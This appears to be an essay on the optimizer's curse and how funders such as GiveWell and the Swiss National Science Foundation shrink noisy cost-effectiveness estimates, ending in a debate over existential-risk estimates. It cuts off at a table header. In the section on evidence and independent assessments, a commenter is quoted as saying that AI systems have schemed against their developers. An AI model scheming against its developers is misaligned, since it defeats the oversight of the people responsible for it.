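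Practice helps bidders avoid the winner's curse, but perhaps only in familiar conditions. Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, found that experienced bidders made money in groups of three or four but tended to lose it in groups of six or seven.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied selection without an auction. Participants estimated an average from a selected set of numbers, and many averaged only the ones they could see. For many of them, the missing numbers did not come to mind. Professional grantmakers may do better than students, but they have less chance to learn from their mistakes than bidders, who find out at once what the jar was worth.

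### From fast feedback to research grants

GiveWell's work with governments is closer to research funding than an A/B test is, because the results depend on other people's decisions. Between 2017 and 2022, the share of Tanzanian health facilities stocking the pneumonia drug amoxicillin rose from about 50% to 90%. But the government wanted this anyway, and stocks of other medicines also rose, though more slowly. GiveWell therefore has low confidence in the increase in the grant's estimated cost-effectiveness from 5× to 9×, and in the webinar its staff described the grant as about as cost-effective as they had first modelled.

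Funders can usually learn even less from research grants. For the hypothetical grant to build a test for AI models, a funder could see whether the team finished the test and whether developers adopted it, but could not check the other three factors. Even if the funder learned the right values for the first two factors from many similar grants, the error spread would fall only from 0.67 to 0.52 orders of magnitude.

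Selection inflates estimates of the value of research grants just as it does for website features, but the overstatement measured for website features can't be assumed to be the same size for grants, because it depends on how widely the errors vary relative to the true values. GiveWell's later estimates typically differ from the originals by a factor of about two, even though most of its lookbacks did not test large parts of each model. Errors in estimates of speculative research are probably larger, and if the true values vary no more widely, the highest estimates will be further from the truth.

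## Where can a funder get the prior and the error spread?

Shrinkage requires a prior spread and an error spread, but a list of estimates shows only the two combined. Suppose the estimates for a batch of grants have a variance of 0.5, in squared orders of magnitude. True differences between the grants might account for 0.4 of this and errors for 0.1, which makes the weight on the estimate 0.8. The same list could also result if true differences account for 0.1 and errors for 0.4, which makes the weight 0.2.

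To gauge the error in a grantmaker's guess, a funder can ask several people to estimate the same grants and see how far they disagree. It cannot calculate that error the way a company can for an A/B test.

### What disagreement reveals

Some errors belong to one evaluator, who might misread a budget. Others affect everyone who looks at the grant. A persuasive pilot study that happens to be wrong will mislead all its readers in the same direction. An evaluator's estimate can therefore be written as

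V = μ + b + e,

where μ is the grant's true value, b is the error that all the evaluators make about that grant, and e is the error of one evaluator. If the three parts are independent, the differences between evaluators reveal the variance of e. The covariance between two evaluators' estimates, which measures how far they rise and fall together across grants, equals the variance of μ plus the variance of b. Nothing in the estimates separates those two.

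A funder that overlooks b will mistake shared error for real differences between grants. If μ, b and e each have a spread of half an order of magnitude, two evaluators' estimates have a correlation of 0.67, and the funder will give a single estimate a weight of 0.67. The correct weight is 0.33. Adding evaluators makes the mistake worse. With ten, the funder will give the average estimate a weight of 0.95, while the correct weight is 0.48 and can never exceed 0.5, however many evaluators the funder asks.

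### Ranking proposals in Switzerland

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, tried this approach on real proposals. The foundation is Switzerland's main public funder of research, and several members of the team worked for it. Its assessors score proposals from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). In the model, the score that assessor j gives to proposal i is

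overall mean + θ_i + λ_ij + residual error.

θ_i is the proposal's quality relative to the average, and λ_ij is the assessor's leaning, which centres on a negative number for a strict assessor and a positive number for a generous one. The model estimates the variance of each part from the scores, so the funder need not supply a prior spread. It then shrinks each estimate of θ_i toward zero.

The team ranked proposals by expected rank. To calculate a proposal's expected rank, they took the probability that each rival is at least as good, added up these probabilities, and added 1. A proposal that has an even chance against each of two rivals and is certain to beat the rest has an expected rank of 2.

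They used two sets of scores from 2020. One came from five panels awarding fellowships to junior researchers. These panels discussed only the 79 proposals that referees had placed between clear acceptances and clear rejections, and the members scored them remotely without seeing each other's scores. The other covered all 353 proposals for project grants in mathematics, natural sciences and engineering.

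| | Fellowships | Project grants |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in proposal quality | 0.13 to 0.18 | 1.13 |
| Share of the variance in single scores that comes from differences between proposals | 31% to 50% | 82% to 85% |

The share in the last row is the weight that one assessor's score should get if assessors shared no errors. It is much lower for the fellowships mainly because the referees had already removed the best and worst proposals, so the ones left were much more alike. The fellowship assessors were not much worse, since the figures imply that a single score had a noise variance of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in the fellowship panels and a little over 0.2 in the project panels.

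Heyard and colleagues drew a provisional funding line at the last proposal the budget could cover. Any proposal whose 50% credible interval for its rank overlapped that line could go into a lottery. A 50% credible interval has an even chance of containing the true rank. Three of the fellowship panels needed no lottery. In the medicine panel and the science and engineering panel, the method recommended choosing two out of four proposals at random. The team calls the 50% level a political choice to keep the lottery groups small, since a 90% interval would have put more proposals into the draw. They also cite a calculation that reliably detecting small differences between average scores would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal.

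If every panel member scores every proposal, a strict member lowers all the averages equally, and the simplest version of the model ranks the proposals exactly as the averages do. The order changes when members are absent or have conflicts of interest, because a proposal that the strictest member did not score has an inflated average, and the model corrects for this.

The team tested the rankings on simulated panels in which ten assessors scored 50 proposals and up to a fifth of the scores were missing. Ranking by simple averages gave a root-mean-square error of about 2.1 places from the true rank. The simplest Bayesian model reduced this to 1.9 places, and the most complicated one did only slightly better.

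The simulated assessors shared no errors, so the test could not show how well the method works when assessors do share them. Real reviewers probably share some. Heyard and colleagues cite evidence that peer reviewers are biased against risky and highly interdisciplinary research, and a model that uses only their scores will treat that bias as low quality. A second panel can expose errors peculiar to the first. In a Finnish study that Heyard and colleagues describe, two panels assessed the same proposals, and their agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was the same when the researchers used the average of the reviewers' scores instead of the score after discussion, so discussion had not made the panels more consistent. But two panels can still share the prejudices of their profession, and agreement between them would not show how many lives saved a score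 of 5 represents.

### GiveWell's adjustments to inputs

GiveWell relies mostly on judgement to decide how much to discount its evidence. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, explains that staff adjust the individual inputs to a model instead of its final result. They treat the measured effects of three programmes very differently:

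| Effect | Multiplier | GiveWell's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood deworming on adult income | 0.13 | Nobody has replicated the result, and it is large compared with the effects on schooling |
| Vitamin A on child deaths | 0.74 | The trials may be weaker, and the biological mechanism is less clear |
| Seasonal preventive drugs on malaria | About 1 | Several well-run trials gave fairly consistent results |

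If we read these multipliers as weights in the α formula with a prior mean of zero, the error spread is 2.6 times the prior spread for deworming and 0.6 times for vitamin A. GiveWell does not calculate them this way. It considers its method informally Bayesian and says that writing down a distribution for every input would take a lot of time and still be very subjective. A trial's published confidence interval would not be enough to give the error spread, since it doesn't cover doubts about whether the researchers measured the right thing.

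GiveWell could instead enter all the data at face value and shrink only the final estimate. It doesn't, mainly because its staff have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise a person's income than of how cost-effective a deworming programme could plausibly be. Adjusting only the final estimate would also leave GiveWell without a best guess about the effect on income and make mistakes in the inputs harder to notice.

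Adjusting inputs separately gives the right total if the remaining errors are independent, because the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. If one optimistic person supplied several of the inputs, the errors aren't independent. Two surprisingly high inputs from the same person are stronger evidence of optimism than one, so each needs a larger discount than it would alone. Separate adjustments also miss structural mistakes in the model, such as counting a benefit twice. GiveWell informally checks the total for this reason. If a model rates one programme at 20× and another at 10×, but staff had thought them equally good, staff look for the inputs responsible and reconsider those.

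The method also fails when staff forget to be sceptical. GiveWell's model of mosquito nets reduced their value by 59% in Chad and by 14% in neighbouring Nigeria because of insecticide resistance. The figures came from averages of laboratory tests, and within many countries the share of mosquitoes killed in those tests ranged from 0% to 100%. GiveWell concluded that the model mostly reflected noise and might be diverting money from Chad. In another case, it had divided one set of disease estimates by another and calculated that rotavirus caused 2% of deaths from diarrhoea among young children in the Indian state of Bihar and 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. The 2% figure implied that the rotavirus vaccine would prevent almost none of these deaths in Bihar, although a trial in India had found that it cut severe stomach infections by 54%. Splitting data by region, age and disease produces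 many small, noisy numbers, and a funder that uses them to look for the best location will tend to choose one whose value is overestimated.

GiveWell also adjusts for side effects and risks that it does not model in detail. *GiveWell's approach to supplementary adjustments uses questionable priors*, an entry to a contest for criticism of GiveWell, counts more than 60 of these adjustments and argues that guessing cautiously at them amounts to using a prior of zero. This is conservative for possible benefits but favours the programme when the effect is a possible harm, since staff who know little about the harm will deduct little for it. Nine of the 18 negative adjustments were exactly 10%, which looks more like a convention than an estimate.

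Applying the same degree of scepticism to different kinds of model is harder still. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) compares two analyses of how many deaths clean water prevents, judges both overconfident, and leaves open how to penalise them fairly when they differ in complexity and assumptions.

### Checking the multipliers

GiveWell says that it does not know whether its adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, because it almost never observes the true values. Its later work on vitamin A nevertheless provides a partial check:

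| | April 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in child deaths reported by the trials | 24% | 19% |
| Discount for weaknesses in the trials | 25% | None for publication bias |
| Reduction expected where GiveWell funds or models the programme | 4% to 12% | 1% to 11% |

The earlier figures come from GiveWell's *Vitamin A Supplementation* (2024), which says that staff used no statistical method to allow for publication bias. Rafe Meager and Witold Wiecek then found that correcting for it statistically would halve the estimated effect. According to GiveWell's 2026 podcast *Scrutinizing One of Our Longest-Funded Programs*, staff next limited the analysis to the 11 large trials designed to measure deaths, which would have been hard for researchers to hide. They also asked two experienced trialists, who knew of no such trials that had gone unpublished.

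The 11 trials give a reduction of 19%. The old multiplier of 0.74 had lowered 24% to about 18%, so the informal discount came very close to the result of a much longer analysis. This is mildly encouraging, though both figures come from the same organisation and overlapping evidence.

Most of the remaining fall, from 19% to a median of 4%, comes from differences between the trials and the programmes that GiveWell funds. Researchers ran most of the trials in the 1980s and 1990s, when measles and vitamin A deficiency were more common. The trials also gave the vitamin every five months on average, while the programmes give it every six, which by itself lowers the expected effect by 17%. Even a perfectly measured trial would need these corrections. A funder that used a single shrinkage factor for both noise and changed conditions could easily correct well for the noise but misjudge the effect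 of the conditions.

A funder can also learn about its error spread from revisions to its estimates. GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)* (2025) reports that estimates for the programme had swung significantly over three years. GiveWell therefore gave weight to considerations outside the model wherever an estimate was within 2× of its funding bar of 8×. It funded Burkina Faso at 6.9×, partly because a recent survey there had found high vitamin A deficiency on two measures. If estimates often move by 2× when staff rework them, the error spread is probably at least that large. It may be much larger, because revisions don't reveal the errors that staff never correct.

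Those errors could cause some of the differences between places. Estimates for locations in the same grant ranged from 7× to 79×, and they depend partly on rates of vitamin A deficiency. A 2021 survey in Nigeria found deficiency in 54% of young children by one blood measure and 1.2% by another. GiveWell now combines the two measures and is funding research into why they differ.

The multiplier of 0.13 for deworming has had no similar check, because GiveWell left the effect on income unchanged when it reviewed its deworming grants in India. It estimated their value at 8×, with a 25th percentile of 2× and a 75th percentile of 16×.

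### The objection that the data do not exist

Christian Smith led work on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his roughly two and a half years there. In 2019 he argued in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that Bayesian corrections are unworkable for most of the funding decisions in which the curse matters. He accepts that they may work very well for an organisation that has many past estimates and precise measurements of what the same options turned out to be worth. Funders seldom have these, because nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most charitable programmes and some causes are too new to have a record.

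The writer David Chapman uses the term "wrong-way reduction" for a solution that looks simple but is harder than the original problem. Christian Smith thinks that adding a prior is often a case of this. To work out from the formula how far to trust an estimate, the funder must first describe the true values of all comparable grants, which it understands no better than the estimate. It therefore guesses, and the mathematics makes the guess look better founded than it is.

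Christian Smith gives an example of how weak such guesses can be. Asked for the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a brain in a computer) in his lifetime, he might think of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settle on 1 in 1,000. An expected-value calculation would treat that number the same way as the 50% chance that a coin lands heads. Giving every possibility the same probability does not solve the problem either, because, as Smith writes, a state of ignorance "is not a probability distribution".

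Christian Smith also criticises Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who suggested relying on an intuitive prior but said that explicit calculations are rarely reasonable. Smith suspects that Karnofsky's intuitions are not really priors, because anyone who can draw a prior can do the calculation, and would call the process critical thinking.

One reply is that a funder cannot avoid having a prior. Christian Smith quotes a version of this from Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that people have to turn all their uncertainty into a probability in order to act. The reply is partly right. A funder that ranks grants by their raw estimates is behaving as though every estimate deserved the same weight and every grant had the same prior mean, which is a strong and usually bad assumption. If the prior mean is zero, a funder that prefers a grounded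 estimate of 100 lives to a speculative one of 1,000 is behaving as though the speculative estimate deserved less than a tenth of the weight of the grounded one.

But a choice like that is consistent with many priors, and the one that a funder's behaviour implies may be wrong. Christian Smith also rejects the premise, since he does not think he has to use probabilistic decision theory to decide how to act. The reply does show that raw estimates are not a neutral option, but it does not provide the missing data.

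A more practical reply is that funders can judge reliability roughly, even if they can't measure it. Almost anyone would trust several consistent trials more than one surprising study, and one study more than a chain of guesses. But if two grants have the same prior and both estimates are above its mean, ranking the estimates by reliability is enough to identify the better grant only when the more reliable estimate is also at least as high. When the less reliable estimate is higher, the funder needs to know how much less reliable it is.

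Rough ranges may be enough for this. Suppose that the prior mean is zero, that a grounded estimate of 100 lives deserves a weight between 0.7 and 0.9, and that a speculative estimate deserves a weight between 0.1 and 0.3. The grounded grant then has a posterior mean of 70 to 90 lives:

| Speculative estimate | Its posterior mean | Better grant |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 to 60 | Grounded |
| 500 | 50 to 150 | Depends on the weights |
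| 1,000 | 100 to 300 | Speculative |

The funder can decide without settling on a prior in the first and last cases, but not in the middle one, where a precise-looking answer would hide that problem. The ranges are still judgements, and if the weight on the speculative estimate might be as low as 0.01, even an estimate of 1,000 is no longer enough to decide. Christian Smith considers GiveWell's uncertainties minor compared with those elsewhere in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. His objection is therefore strongest for the most speculative grants, where the prior also has the most influence on the answer. A funder can still use the formula to find out which decisions depend on knowledge it lacks.

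### Which grants are comparable?

Even a funder with good records has to decide which ones to use. The invented grant to build a test for AI models could be grouped with all AI safety grants, with research by small new teams, or with attempts to persuade companies to adopt a safety measure. Shrinking its estimate of 4 microdooms toward a reference class with a mean and spread of 1 gave 1.6. With the same error spread, another reasonable-sounding class, with a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.5, gives 0.42, just over a quarter as much.

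A narrow reference class is more relevant but usually has few members, so the funder learns little about its mean and even less about its spread. A broad class has more members, but many of them may have little in common with the grant. The Swiss scores also show that a funder cannot take a weight from one pool and apply it to another without adjustment. If a funder measured reliability on all its applications and applied the result to a shortlist, it would shrink the shortlisted estimates too little, because shortlisted proposals are more alike.

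The US National Institutes of Health uses the last three rounds of review as its reference class. It compares each proposal's average score with the scores from those rounds, which puts an unusually strong or weak batch in context. But Heyard and colleagues point out that it ignores the uncertainty in the scores when it draws the funding line.

Reference classes are often easier to find for inputs than for whole grants, which is another argument for GiveWell's approach. Nigeria is an obvious comparison for insecticide resistance in Chad. For the invented grant, a funder could look up how often small research teams finish the tools they propose and how often companies adopt outside safety tests. The funder would still have to judge the two factors about catastrophe, and most of the error might be in those.

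### Correcting an estimate twice

An estimate may already include the scepticism that a funder plans to add. GiveWell gives this reason for rejecting Noah Haber's proposal to rank programmes by a low percentile of their modelled results. If GiveWell's inputs already represent its considered beliefs, a further penalty for uncertainty moves the estimates away from those beliefs.

Correcting an estimate twice distorts speculative grants the most. Suppose that deworming and vitamin A each have a raw estimate of 100, and that GiveWell's multipliers apply to the whole estimate. One correction reduces the estimates to 13 and 74. If a donor applies the same multipliers again, they fall to 1.7 and 55, and vitamin A goes from looking about six times as good as deworming to more than 30 times as good.

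Outsiders can find it hard to tell what an estimate already includes. One donor asked GiveWell whether figures such as its preliminary 35× for expanding syphilis tests in pregnancy allowed for the optimizer's curse, or whether donors should shrink them. Miranda, replying for GiveWell, said that the figures included its adjustments, and gave examples such as wasted funds and the chance that another funder would have paid. Those adjustments correct for things the basic model leaves out and would be necessary even if every input were exactly right, so they do not deal with the curse. The reply did not mention the discounts for unreliable evidence, which do deal with it.

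Some inputs to a funder's model may already have been shrunk. GiveWell takes many of its disease burden figures from a research institute whose Bayesian models have already smoothed the data, so shrinking them again for sampling noise would correct for that noise twice. Staff estimates can raise the same problem. If one grantmaker gives a 10% chance of success after allowing for applicants' usual optimism, and another gives 30% without doing so, a uniform discount penalises the more careful of the two. A funder that plans to shrink its staff's estimates should tell them whether to supply raw numbers or final beliefs.

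With enough later results, a funder could test whether its estimates need more shrinkage. If they are already posterior means, a grant with an estimate 10× higher than another's should turn out 10× better on average. On a graph of later values against original estimates, the best-fitting line should then have a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the funder should shrink its estimates further, and a slope above 1 means it has shrunk them too much. For the eight GiveWell grants with both an original and a later estimate, the slope is about −0.2. Without the vitamin A grant in Nigeria, it is about 0.6. Eight grants are too few to choose a correction, and any errors shared by the original and later estimates would make the slope too high.

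## Does the curse undercut the case for existential-risk grants?

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky argued that shrinkage could overturn a common case for supporting charities that try to prevent human extinction. Many people had told GiveWell that saving humanity is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success makes these charities the best ones to fund. Karnofsky replied that a rough estimate of an enormous benefit should hardly affect a donor's decision.

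### Why a larger claim can count for less

Karnofsky objected that ranking charities by raw estimates gives no credit for better evidence. Suppose you could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you went by the raw estimates, you would leave the child and fund the research.

His formal model combines a normal prior with normal errors. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Karnofsky measured value in prior spreads, so the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. He then supposed that an estimate of X is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, which makes the error spread X as well. The weight on the estimate is then α = 1/(X² + 1), and

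posterior mean = X/(X² + 1).

| Estimate (X) | Weight on the estimate (α) | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001 |

The posterior mean peaks at X = 1 and then falls toward zero. This discount is far larger than what people usually consider cautious. If a donor gives an estimate of one million a 0.01% chance of being right and otherwise assumes a value of zero, the expected value is still 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula gives a millionth.

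In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky added more evidence to the model. If k independent estimates all equal X and are equally rough, the posterior mean is kX/(k + X²). This peaks at √k/2, when X = √k, so nine estimates that agree can raise the posterior mean to 1.5. He concluded that a donor with poor information should look for more independent support for a charity instead of a higher estimate.

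The fall in the posterior mean requires errors that grow with the estimate, as well as a normal prior. If the error spread is fixed, α is constant and a higher estimate always leads to a higher posterior mean. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the donors' group Giving What We Can, doubted that errors grow as fast as Karnofsky assumed, and suggested an error spread of X/2 or √X. With X/2, the peak moves to X = 2 and doubles to 1. With √X, the posterior mean is X/(X + 1), which rises toward 1 without ever falling.

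### The shape of the prior

Ord agreed with Karnofsky that donors should shrink their estimates, and wrote that Giving What We Can already did so informally. But he objected to the prior. In his comments on the first post, he argued that neither a normal nor a lognormal distribution is right for cases like Pascal's mugging. He wrote that even health programmes don't quite fit a lognormal, because some do harm, so their value is negative, and some save as much money as they cost, so their benefit per dollar has no limit. Karnofsky answered that a lognormal prior was more reasonable in extreme cases than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument did not depend on it.

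Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that a normal prior gives a charity less than one chance in hundreds of billions of being seven standard deviations better than the median. Someone who held this prior could never believe that one charity was a hundred times as good as another at the 90th percentile, because a hoax or a mistake would always be a more likely explanation for the evidence. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving work in rich ones.

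Shulman also derived an absurd result, which he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and populous future, then some past projects, such as tracking large asteroids, were immensely valuable. The normal prior assigns almost no probability to any project being that valuable. Anyone who accepts the prior must therefore conclude, without examining any evidence about the risks, that humanity has no such future.

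Karnofsky conceded that values measured in lives are not normally distributed, but he thought his conclusions would hold under any prior in which the probability of a value of at least X falls faster than X rises. For a power-law prior with errors proportional to the estimate, this is exactly the right condition. As the estimate X grows, its error becomes so wide that it can no longer distinguish between values that are likely under the prior. Values near X have a prior probability roughly proportional to X^(1 − a), so they add an amount proportional to X^(2 − a) to the posterior mean. If a is above 2, this contribution shrinks as X grows and the posterior mean falls back toward the prior mean, whereas if a is below 2, the posterior mean keeps rising. Bing's experiments, with an a of about 2.3, narrowly meet Karnofsky's condition.

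### What Karnofsky had and had not claimed

Steven Kaas replied in 2013, with funding from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. He warned against shrinking estimates that already include a prior. He mainly argued that shrinkage can make existential-risk charities a bad choice only if the prior treats very high returns as almost impossible, and that nothing justifies such a prior.

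The first of his two rough calculations was about asteroid surveys. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the risk is one in a million per century. Surveys costing about $100 million had ruled out an imminent impact of that size. If such an impact would kill everyone, the surveys saved an expected 10,000 living people, at $10,000 each, as well as a millionth of humanity's future. Kaas put the cost of saving a life through international aid at $1,000. The surveys were therefore competitive with aid if humanity's whole future is worth about ten times as much as the lives of everyone now alive.

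For AI risk, he used Anna Salamon's estimate that research would save eight living people per dollar. Assuming that estimate is either right or worth nothing, aid is the better choice only if the estimate has less than about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right.

Kaas added that good evidence can overcome a tiny prior probability. A particular passer-by in a foreign city is very unlikely to be an old friend of yours, but seeing their face can settle the question. A face is stronger evidence than a rough estimate, however, because strangers rarely look exactly like your friends. If estimates have an error spread of two orders of magnitude, a given estimate is only about seven times as likely to come from a grant worth that amount as from one worth 10,000 times less.

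Karnofsky answered that he agreed with Kaas's conclusion and had never claimed otherwise. He thought shrinkage undercuts the case for an existential-risk charity only if the charity has no strong argument that it can make a difference and relies on a tiny chance of a huge benefit. He also said that his prior described how good an action is compared with the alternatives, not how many lives it saves. If humanity has a vast future, curing people today may also affect that future, for example by speeding up development. This possibility raises the value of ordinary charity and narrows the gap between it and existential-risk charity.

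The philosopher Nick Beckstead supported Karnofsky on another point. He argued that past successes such as smallpox vaccination show that some outcomes were extraordinary, but the prior is about expected value. A grant's true value differs from its outcome in the same way. Refuting a narrow prior would require showing that donors could have known at the time how much better these projects were than the alternatives. By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that an existential-risk charity needs a strong case but disagreed about how strong.

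### Ranking a hundred threats

The 2011 debate concerned how to adjust the estimate for a single charity. titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, modelled the curse itself, in a simulated ranking of threats to humanity:

1. Draw true extinction probabilities for 100 threats from a power law with a = 2 and a floor of one in ten million.
2. Multiply each by a random lognormal error with a median of 1 and a spread of two orders of magnitude. Round any estimate above 100% down to 100%.
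3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare the estimate with the true probability.

In one run, the top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%. Over several thousand runs, the estimate for the top threat was too high by a median factor of about 60,000. The top threat typically had an estimated probability of around 1 in 100 and a true probability of about 1 in a million.

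titotal then varied the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Median overstatement |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 60,000 |
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 threats | About 1 million |
| Exponent of 1.5 and error spread of 1.5 orders | More than 100 |
| Every threat underestimated 1,000-fold on average | More than 10 |

The exponent affects the overstatement less than the error spread does. Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 has little effect, and lowering it to 1.5 reduces the overstatement moderately. According to titotal's rule of thumb, each extra order of magnitude in the error spread multiplies the overstatement by roughly 100. With an error spread of one order of magnitude, the median overstatement is a factor of about 120.

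titotal also mixed 50 grounded threats, with an error spread of one order, and 50 speculative ones, with a spread of two. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was really four times as dangerous. Ord's book *The Precipice* puts the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. titotal observes that someone with these estimates could still reasonably consider nuclear war the greater risk, if the AI estimate is much less certain.

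### Why the answer is near the floor

In a power law with a = 2, half of all values are within a factor of two of the floor and 90% are within a factor of ten. The true probabilities in titotal's model have a spread of only 0.43 orders of magnitude, while the errors have a spread of two. The funder therefore gives the estimate a weight of less than 5% and learns very little from it.

For a threat estimated at 3%, the power-law discount alone would lower the posterior median by about nine orders of magnitude, to far below the model's floor. The model allows no threats below the floor, so most of the probability is just above it, and the actual posterior median is about four in ten million.

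Even a perfect forecaster would find no large threats in most runs of the model. The most dangerous of the 100 threats typically has a true probability of about 1 in 70,000, and the chance that any of them reaches 1% is about 1 in 1,000. The model can't be used to show that extinction is unlikely, because that is one of its assumptions.

titotal says openly that the floor is arbitrary and was chosen to make the top estimates look realistic. Moving it has almost no effect on the overstatement, because the estimates move with the true values. But the floor needed to produce realistic estimates depends on the error spread. With an error spread of one order, and a floor high enough to keep the top estimate near 3%, the top threat would typically have a true probability of about 1 in 4,000.

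The median also overstates the correction needed by a funder that maximises expected value, which depends on the mean. In titotal's model, an estimate of 3% has a posterior mean of about 1 in 50,000, some 50 times the posterior median. For such a funder, the estimate is too high by a factor of about 1,700, rather than the 60,000 or more implied by the median.

Using averages also weakens two of titotal's other conclusions. titotal calls the apparent benefit of ranking more threats almost entirely illusory because the median true probability of the top threat barely rises. But the top-ranked of 100 threats is on average about 25 times as dangerous as one picked at random. In the mixed ranking, the top grounded threat is on average less than twice as dangerous as the top speculative one, rather than four times as dangerous.

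### Is the error really two orders of magnitude?

The commenter dan.pandori objected that titotal's parameters fully explain the result. The true probabilities span about two orders of magnitude and the errors span eight. dan.pandori thought the range of probabilities was much too narrow and the range of errors probably too wide. titotal replied with the run in the table that uses an exponent of 1.5 and an error spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude. In an example with those settings, the most dangerous threat was seven orders of magnitude worse than the least dangerous, and the top estimate was still about 10,000 times too high.

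The choice of a power law is harder to defend. titotal bases it on wars, earthquakes, floods and other hazards, many of which follow power laws with exponents between 2 and 3. But each of those power laws covers a single kind of hazard, such as earthquakes of different sizes, whereas the model compares different kinds of threat. titotal says this is where the argument is most likely to fail.

There is better evidence that the errors are wide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a survey of AI experts whose estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the wording of a question can change people's estimates enormously. When it asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. When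 it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events and asked them to complete "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million.

The two numbers can't both be right, so at least one format produces errors of several orders of magnitude. But the respondents were members of the public who may never have thought about the question. In the same research, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. These medians differ by less than an order of magnitude. The two groups could share an error, though, and then the closeness of their medians would be little evidence of accuracy.

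### Evidence and independent assessments

Another commenter, Jack_S, argued that titotal's model leaves out learning. He said that several people independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone ranked or quantified threats. Researchers from different backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, later took up the concern because they found the arguments good. Evidence that AI systems can hack and have schemed against their developers has since added to the theory.

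titotal has a different history in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were early advocates of the idea that AI might destroy humanity, their circle overlapped heavily with effective altruism, and Ord worked alongside Bostrom before writing *The Precipice*. If the first estimates were too high, later ones may have inherited the error. Debate might not remove it either. When the Forecasting Research Institute paid forecasters to persuade one another about such risks, few changed their minds.

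The two accounts imply different error spreads. If each assessment has an error spread of two orders of magnitude and the errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of four assessments reduces the spread to one order. If half of the error variance is shared, averaging cannot reduce the spread below 1.4 orders, however many assessments are used. At a spread of 1.4 orders, titotal's model gives a median overstatement by a factor of about 2,000.

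The judgements of people newly concerned about AI risk are hard to classify as independent. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had long worried more about climate change than about AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes studying the subject after agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He now takes the risk more seriously, but is far too uncertain to defend a particular position. He also says he finds it hard to separate his own ideas from what he has read, and that even his own are probably standard. A judgement like this is some evidence that the arguments survive scrutiny by a capable outsider, but it shares many inputs with earlier judgements.

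Some critics would discard the numbers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. She objects that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* likewise argues that such forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful. If these critics are right, a funder should give the 10% figure very little weight. The funder's estimate would then depend mostly on the prior, which has no better data behind it, so discounting the figure doesn't show that the risk is small.

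### One prior for health and extinction?

Jim Buhler, also commenting on titotal's model, accepts shrinking estimates for health programmes because he knows that few of them are extraordinarily effective. But he would be surprised if a grant to reduce extinction risk were worth about as much as a typical health programme, rather than being far better or far worse.

This is a fair objection to shrinking both kinds of grant toward the average health programme, but titotal's model instead draws its threats from a distribution of threats. The curse can also arise without a common prior, which affects only the size of the correction.

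Karnofsky considers all giving opportunities together an important reference class. In the comments on his second post, he wrote that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, and that few of these worked out. This record may be better evidence about the errors in such estimates than about the value of new grants. Even if the value of bed nets reveals nothing about the value of AI safety research, past failures of calculations that predicted enormous value suggest how far to trust new ones. But Kaas thought the record was weak evidence. If each project had only a 10% chance of visible success, a few failures are about what one would expect.

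A funder that uses separate priors still has to compare the results, and for speculative grants the priors largely determine the answer. If the estimate for an extinction grant gets 5% of the weight on a log scale, raising that estimate a hundredfold raises the posterior median by only 26%, while raising the prior median a hundredfold raises the posterior median about 80-fold.

### From threats to grants

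The value of a grant depends on more than the size of the threat it addresses. In response to titotal's ranking, the commenter simon pointed out that a funder also needs to know how much an extra dollar changes the outcome, which is uncertain too. In simon's view, this extra uncertainty brings the expected impact of many projects aimed at the far future close to zero.

The invented grant to build a test for AI models shows how much the correction matters. Its estimate of 20 microdooms per million dollars includes a 4% chance of catastrophe. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, that the other four factors are right, and that the 4% is too high by the amounts in titotal's model:

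| Correction to the 4% | Microdooms per $1 million | Cost per living person saved |
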